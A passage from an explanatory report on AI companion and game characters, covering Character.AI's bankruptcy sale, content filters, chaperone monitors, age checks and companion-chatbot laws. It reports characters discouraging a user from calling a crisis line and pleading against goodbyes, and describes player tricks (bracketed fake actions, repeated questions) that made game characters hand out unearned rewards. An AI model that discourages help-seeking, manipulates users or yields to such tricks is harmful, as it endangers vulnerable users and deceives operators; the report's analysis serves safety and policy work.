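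Harrison Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism found many characters on the platform devoted to suicide, some with descriptions that claimed expertise in preventing it. When a reporter told one of these characters that they wanted help from other people, it responded as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a crisis line. As in the possessive farewell, the character seems to treat other people in the user's life as rivals, which is more dangerous when the user needs urgent help.

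### When the company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It wanted to sell the platform under court supervision and warned that it would shut the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. Meanwhile, users could download their data or delete their accounts.

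Downloading a transcript is a poor way to save a character, because the character depends on its persona, the language model that plays it and whatever the system remembers of earlier conversations. The transcript alone doesn't let a user keep talking to the character. Pasting it into another chatbot could produce a fair imitation, although the grief over Replika and ChatGPT suggests that some users would not accept the result as the same companion.

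Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI's assets for sale included private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The sale also covered IP addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. People had told characters with names like "therapist" about self-harm and eating disorders.

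State attorneys general tried to impose nine conditions on the sale of Character.ai. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the 48-page draft contract included none of them. On 14 November, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been registered in Delaware the day before. The company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer secret. The proposed $10 million cash contract did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit what it could do with the data.

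By late November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) objected that the plan had no safeguards for the people whose conversations were for sale. The states asked the court, at a minimum, to exclude children's chats and other sensitive information from the sale.

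Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's brand, apps and AI models on 1 December. It bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bid works out at about $1.50 for each US account. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, still calls the main buyer a "mystery company".

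Under the deal, users keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the company insists that it is not selling to a data buyer. It will not transfer the accounts of anyone under 18. This only partly meets one of the states' main demands, because they also objected to the sale of chats that users had written as minors. The exclusion, as the company words it, doesn't clearly protect chats that an 18-year-old wrote at 15, or those of a child who gave a false age. The court will hold a hearing on the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

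If the court approves the sale, most characters will survive, at least at first. But the new owner will control the models and can alter every character at once, as Replika did in 2023. People had created 18 million characters on the platform by 2025, according to Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*. Luria and colleagues had warned against giving a community a false sense that it owned its bot. A bankrupt company has now auctioned the system that these people's characters run on.

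### Would a character in a community be safer?

None of these studies measured dependence on a character that talks to a whole community, so this entire comparison is inferred from private chats and from what is known about Catherine and Neuro-sama.

Public replies probably protect people somewhat. If Catherine had begged a player not to log off, two hundred others could have read it, and somebody would have laughed at her or told the moderators. It is also easier to leave a busy channel without saying goodbye, which gives the character no obvious moment to object. On Twitch, the broadcast ends for everybody when the streamer stops it, whereas a companion app is open all night. But this protection ends once the character accepts direct messages.

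Other members may matter more than the publicity. *Human 2.0?* points out that using a companion, unlike using social media, involves no contact with other people. A community character brings its followers into contact with each other. A lonely member who joins because of Catherine might stay because of the players who argue about her. Members could also come to prefer the character to each other, like the player who found talking to Catherine more meaningful than general chat with other players.

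A four-day event gives people little time to become dependent, and they know when it will end. Neuro-sama has streamed for four years, and nearly all the fans in Ye and colleagues' survey said that her streams made them feel relaxed and comfortable. That isn't dependence, but dependence could go unnoticed in such a habit. Friends outside the fan community might worry about a person who watches every stream and talks about nothing else, but friends inside it would see a model member and give them a badge.

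Shared enthusiasm can also make a needy persona more effective, because a plea from such a character reaches thousands of people who can then encourage each other to respond. Sympathy for the supposedly neglected Evil Neuro, for example, turned some casual viewers into loyal ones. This can work like a guilt trip even if nobody planned it.

Payment makes this more worrying. A companion app that delays a goodbye gains a few minutes of attention, but a streamed character that seems hurt or lonely can immediately bring in paid messages and gift subscriptions, and everyone can see who gave them. Most of the paying fans in that survey said they paid out of affection, so most of them probably don't feel exploited, but an unscrupulous operator would use that same affection. Operators could reduce the risk by preventing a character from linking its feelings to money, and those who don't intend to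 exploit fans would lose little by doing so.

When a community loses its AI character, all its members lose it on the same day. The reaction to Replika's update gives some idea of what might follow, since its users had talked to their companions privately but grieved in a shared forum. Members who understand the loss can comfort each other better than relatives who find it absurd. But they can also keep each other upset, and someone who was only disappointed may read a hundred desperate posts and conclude that they should feel worse. A moderator who expects this could open a separate channel for discussing the loss and have someone there who knows what to do when a member writes that they can't cope.

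An ending within the story might make the loss easier for members. Catherine's writers could have her leave Skuld City, which would give members a reason for her absence and a chance to say goodbye. An operator who goes bankrupt or a developer who falls ill may not have time to write such an ending. OpenAI's advance notice did not prevent an angry response to GPT-5, so a farewell would help members who already saw the character as part of a story more than those who had come to depend on her.

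## Moderation, disclosure, age limits and law

Most safeguards act on single messages. Besides filtering words, as Catherine's team did, operators can limit topics, have the character refuse some requests, bring in moderators or ask for proof of age. Researchers have tested very few of these measures on characters that talk to a whole community, so much of the evidence comes from public failures.

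### Filters, and what a crowd does to them

An input filter can block a message before it reaches the language model, and an output filter can block the model's reply before anyone sees it. Either filter can be a list of words or a second model that classifies text by its meaning.

In May 2025, Epic Games added Darth Vader to its online shooter *Fortnite*. Players could recruit him to their squad and talk to him aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his answers, and the game played them in an imitation of the late James Earl Jones's voice, with his family's approval. Epic had written instructions for the model and added filters. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that on the first day, a player swore at Vader and he swore back. In another clip, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur, and Epic said he was responding to a prompt about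 carcinogens. Epic announced fixes for both problems the same day.

A filter that read only players' messages would probably have let a word like "carcinogens" through, so catching the slur required checking the reply. Some embarrassing replies would get past any filter. Standing near an officially licensed Jeep in the game, Vader told a player that the Force was a far more potent ally than a Jeep Wrangler. The reply was polite and in character, but it may have displeased the sponsor.

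A crowd makes failures nearly certain. If each attempt to provoke a character has a probability p of getting past the filters, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the filters stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, one person who tries 20 times has a 2% chance of getting at least one through. A crowd that makes 5,000 attempts, about as many as the messages in Catherine's channel on an average day, has a chance above 99%. These figures are calculated as if attempts were independent, but players copy what worked in other people's clips, so real failures probably come in bursts. Players who post their successes also show the developer what to fix.

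Filters also don't help when players trick a character without writing anything offensive. *Where Winds Meet*, a Chinese martial-arts role-playing game, reached players worldwide in November 2025 with some non-player characters run by language models. One player convinced a character named Zhao Dali that he had fathered a child, according to PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*. GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* describes two ways players collected rewards without doing the task. The characters put their own gestures in brackets, so some players wrote in brackets that they had finished the job, and the characters believed them. Others repeated a character's last words back as a question until it gave in.

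The first trick works because speech and events reach the model as the same kind of text. The remedy is to have the program check the game's own records, so that a character can promise a reward but the program gives it only if the quest log shows a finished task. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), which introduces a toolkit for *Fortnite* creators, includes an example that partly does this. A player must reach a certain level and persuade a guard before the city gates open. Players may well persuade the guard, but talking won't raise their level if the game tracks it.

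The developer of *Where Winds Meet* said little about these issues. Its statement of 23 November 2025, *Hearts Unite as the Winds Meet*, listed fixes to connections, translations and puzzle clues but did not mention the talking characters. *Dev AMA Recap (July 8)*, which summarised a question session the following July, said the team would act against players who exploit unintended mechanics. It is unclear whether this applies to players who use conversation to trick easily persuaded characters.

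### Topic limits and refusal in character

Somebody who examined *Fortnite*'s code found that Vader's instructions ruled out romance, politics and negative remarks about bodies, among other subjects. Epic has since written rules for people who build their own characters with its toolkit. They may not create characters that give medical or mental health guidance or play a romantic partner, or design characters to bypass the safety systems. Creators who break the rules can lose their accounts. When Epic announced the rules in April 2026, creators could test their characters but not yet publish them, so the rules had not been tried on characters open to the public.

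Rules like these fail if nobody enforces them. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI runs a keyword filter on the text creators enter, but they still found a character whose description contained the word "pedophile". They reported the character to the company, and it was still online several months later.

A rule about personas also doesn't limit what players bring up. Catherine and Nalo, the café owner in *Petit Planet*, both turned down players' advances in character, which keeps the story going. Epic told Game File that Vader eventually leaves the squad if a player keeps trying to make him break the rules, and that the player can't recruit him again in that session.

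This stops one persistent player for an evening, but not the next player, who may have watched the first one's clips. When Vader leaves, the rest of the squad presumably loses him too. Epic has not published figures on whether the threat reduced the number of attempts.

### Stepping out of the story in a crisis

When a player is thinking of suicide, the program should stop the fiction and give the number of a crisis service, as laws in California and New York now require of companion chatbots. Refusing in character, whether by changing the subject or by pleading with the player as, for example, a hunted hacker, delays telling the player about real help.

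Recognising a crisis is the first step, and it is hard in a story full of danger. "I can't go on" may come from a player whose character has just been shot. Suppose that five of a day's 5,000 messages come from people in real distress, and that a program catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. It will flag four or five real cases and about 50 harmless ones. An operator should accept that many false alarms, because a needless crisis notice interrupts a role-player for only a few seconds, while someone could die if the program misses a real crisis. In a public channel, the notice is best sent privately so that other members don't see who triggered it.

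### A chaperone for the conversation

Dependence builds up over many conversations, whereas distress can appear in a single sentence. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, propose a second model, or chaperone, that rereads the whole conversation after every message and checks whether it has become parasocial. If the chaperone flags the conversation, the system can end it or rewrite the reply.

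For the test, Claude wrote 30 conversations of 20 messages each. Ten showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a chatbot that flattered the user without such a relationship, and ten showed neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then judged each conversation five times after every message. The researchers compared three rules for how many of the five votes were needed to block a conversation.

| Votes needed | Parasocial blocked | Flattering blocked | Neutral blocked |
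|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The strictest voting rule, which required a unanimous vote, made no mistakes, but with so few conversations the true error rates could still be large. At the 95% confidence level, the chaperone might block up to 14% of harmless conversations and miss up to 26% of parasocial ones. Its speed also suggests that the test conversations were unusually easy to judge. It blocked the parasocial ones after 2.2 messages on average, and one after the user's opening line, which called the chatbot the only source the user still trusted. People seldom declare a real bond so openly. The same family of models wrote and judged the conversations, which probably made the task easier still.

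Rath and colleagues say the chaperone uses about ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) as an ordinary chatbot. The difference comes from how often each one rereads the conversation. If all messages are equally long, a chatbot that writes ten replies reads 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 19 = 100 messages. The chaperone reads 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 20 = 210 messages five times, for a total of 1,050. Since the best rule requires five "yes" votes, the program can stop at the first "no", as the researchers suggest. In a harmless conversation, that usually cuts the total to about 210 messages.

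A chaperone's task would be harder in a community. Many of Neuro-sama's fans call her a daughter, and a model that looks for signs of a bond would flag many of them, although most seem to be having fun. An operator needs to find the few people whose bond is harming them. The 30 conversations can't show whether a chaperone could do that, because none of their users was real.

### Moderators, time limits and spending

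Human moderators understand running jokes and grudges that a filter misses, but they can't read everything. In the logs that Ye and colleagues analysed, Neuro-sama's chat ran at more than seven messages a second.

Moderators can still monitor what the character says. Neuro-sama speaks to everybody at once, so one person can follow everything she says and switch her off if necessary, as a researcher did for BabyBot. The operator of a companion app with a million private chats would have to monitor each one separately. A public character is harder to protect from its audience than a private one, but moderators can more easily protect the audience from what it says, as long as it doesn't also accept direct messages.

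Time limits are usually just reminders, and both California and New York require one every three hours. Most users won't see one, since companion users in the MIT survey seldom talked for even an hour. The heaviest users will, but the law lets them dismiss it and carry on. In September 2026, California went further with a package of laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions for children (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

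Spending has received less attention than time. A monthly cap on paid messages would be simple to build. Developers may adopt other limits to save money, because they pay for every answer an AI character gives. Game File mentions rationing questions or charging for them as ways to control this cost. Rationing would also protect people who can't stop talking to a character, whereas developers would profit from those people if they charged for questions.

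### Age checks

Epic turns Vader off by default for children, and a parent or guardian has to turn him on. This works only if the account lists the child's real age.

In late October 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended chats with characters for users under 18, as Kieserman and colleagues note. The company gave itself until 25 November to enforce the ban and set a limit of two hours a day in the meantime. The ban did not erase young people's existing chats, which later became an issue in the company's bankruptcy.

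To enforce an age limit, a company has to find out how old its users are, and asking for documents creates a new store of sensitive data. To limit this, New York's latest law requires providers to offer several ways to establish age, at least one of which doesn't rely on a government document, and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) summarises a Stanford report that favours checking on the device whether the user is an adult, so that each app would get this information from the phone. The report acknowledges that no trusted third party can yet do this on a large scale.

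That gap matters even more for community characters, because the people who run a game's Discord server see account names and have no age checks of their own. They can restrict a channel to adults, but they rely on Discord to determine which members qualify.

### Immersion and disclosure

A notice that software wrote the story interrupts it and makes the character less absorbing. Operators have three main ways to handle this, which they can combine.

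A label on the account is the least intrusive form of disclosure because it stays visible without interrupting the story. Discord puts a small tag beside every bot's name, so each of Catherine's messages carried one. But people overlook small labels, as Thongbue Wongbandue's case showed. Periodic reminders are harder to overlook, but they arrive at arbitrary moments, including the middle of a death scene, and in a busy channel they scroll away within a minute.

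The third option is to make the character's artificiality part of the story. Neuro-sama's plot is about being an AI and includes a father who edits her code, so viewers can't forget what she is, and they are reminded without breaking their immersion. The drawback is that when a character wonders aloud whether her feelings are real, she is open about being software but also invites the audience to believe that she feels.

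Whichever of these options is used, the character still needs to answer truthfully when someone sincerely asks whether it is a person. If the question was a joke, a truthful answer only briefly interrupts the fun.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most detailed law in force on companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human. They may not let it talk to users without a published protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring people in crisis to help. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and suggestions. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000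 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater. Annual reports on crisis referrals begin in July 2027, but they will count referrals without showing whether anyone got help.

The duty towards minors depends on what the operator "knows", so a company that never asks about age has fewer duties than one that does. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, SB 243 also lost some supporters before it passed, because lawmakers replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted video games and smart speakers. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 does require independent audits of developers' products, and also requires developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children.

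New York requires a notice for adults too. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though at most once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues. A neighbouring section requires a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The attorney general enforces these rules, as Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains.

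A second New York law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for under-18s, including pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and encouraging self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000. The law's reach will depend largely on how the state interprets "pretending to be human". If playing a human character counts, the law forbids Catherine, who is human in her story, and most of the cast of any game with generated dialogue. If the ban covers only deceiving users about what they are talking to, it forbids Big sis Billie's "I'm REAL" but not Catherine.

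The European Union's AI Act takes a lighter approach. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. There is an exception where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, which probably covers Neuro-sama's channel but would not cover a character that joins an ordinary group chat under a human name.

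In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Besides disclosure, the draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide, and a guardian's consent before a minor used a service for emotional companionship. It also barred emotional companions from obstructing a user who wanted to leave, which would cover the pleading replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found.

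The United States has no comparable federal statute. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their AI companions on children and teenagers. The FTC was seeking information and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

### Does SB 243 cover a character in a game?

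SB 243 exempts a bot that is "a feature of a video game", is "limited to replies related to the video game", and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or "maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the video ...". The table applies these conditions to three characters, as if all were available in California today.

| Condition | Zhao Dali in *Where Winds Meet* | Catherine on Discord | Neuro-sama on Twitch |
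|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a video game | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Only replies about the game | No | No | No |
| Can't discuss the three sensitive subjects | Uncertain | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Can't keep up unrelated conversation | Doubtful | No | No |

Zhao Dali seems to be the kind of character the exception was written for, but he told a player how to cook potatoes at home. One recipe may not be a "dialogue", but it is hard to call it a reply about the game. Catherine belongs to DE's world but talks outside the game. Lawyers could argue that a story with voting is itself a video game, since the statute defines the term broadly, but they would still have to explain why GPT-3 could answer questions about anything. Neuro-sama fails the first requirement because she plays video games but is not a feature of one. A game heroine whom a company relaunches as a chatbot would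 probably fail it too. Koei Tecmo did this with Ryza from its *Atelier* series, according to *Popular RPG Series Turns Female Protagonist Into AI Companion* (Haddick, 2026).

A character that fails the exception is a companion chatbot only if it also fits the definition, which requires that it be capable of meeting a user's social needs and able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Zhao Dali falls outside the law if he forgets each player when the conversation ends. Catherine is a borderline case, because players felt sympathy for her but her prompt held only five rounds of chat. Neuro-sama is the most likely of the three to be covered, since she recalls earlier streams and many fans regard her as a friend. If the law covers her, she would hardly need a notice that she is an AI, but her developer would need a crisis protocol for a chat that moves at seven messages a second.

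How many characters the exception covers depends on how "cannot" is interpreted. Read literally, it covers almost no generated characters, because players can get a language model to discuss almost any subject if enough of them try. If it is enough that the developer has instructed the model to avoid a subject, nearly every game character qualifies, even if the instruction works badly. A court will probably choose a standard in between, such as reasonable testing.

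The exception also gives developers who want to stay exempt a reason to have the character ignore a player who mentions suicide, because offering a crisis line could count as discussing self-harm. The safer design is for the game itself to display the number while the character stays silent.

New York's 2025 law has no obvious equivalent of this exception. The law firm Nelson Mullins lists the systems the law excludes, such as customer-service and research tools, and video games are not among them. The law's definition is narrower in another respect, because it refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history or start conversations unprompted, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes. A game's innkeeper who doesn't remember players probably falls outside both states' laws, but one who remembers a player's divorce and asks how they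 are coping may count as an AI companion in New York.

### How strict should the rules be?

Child-safety advocates wanted more than SB 243 and preferred another bill, AB 1064, which Newsom left unsigned, according to Lecher (2025), in *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health*. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that all chatbots default to a setting without a personality for users under 18. It fears a cycle in which lonely people turn to chatbots, pick up bad social habits from them and then find human relationships even harder. Nobody has demonstrated that cycle, but supporters of the proposal can argue that waiting for proof would expose children to the possible harm in the meantime. A default is also easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging each conversation.

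Applied to fiction, however, this rule would be very blunt. Fictional characters such as pirates need personalities, and a 16-year-old who votes on Catherine's escape with two hundred other players is in a very different position from one who confides in a possessive AI boyfriend at two in the morning. Broad definitions have a similar problem. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues that SB 243 might cover even a hotel's booking assistant if it is friendly and remembers returning guests. Large companies can pay lawyers to settle such questions, but the small team behind a four-day event would more likely cancel the event, especially if the team also had to pay for an audit.

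Participants in the workshop behind the Stanford report disagreed about where protecting adults becomes paternalism. The report also describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". If that is right, a list of exempt products will always be wrong for some users, because a game character that one player uses only to get quests may be another player's confidant.

Rules about conduct avoid much of this trouble. A rule could forbid characters to claim to be human when someone sincerely asks, obstruct a goodbye or link their feelings to payment, and it would apply equally to a game, a stream and a companion app. Catherine's writers would have to change almost nothing, since she did none of these things. Regulators would still have to detect violations in private chats, where no other members are watching.
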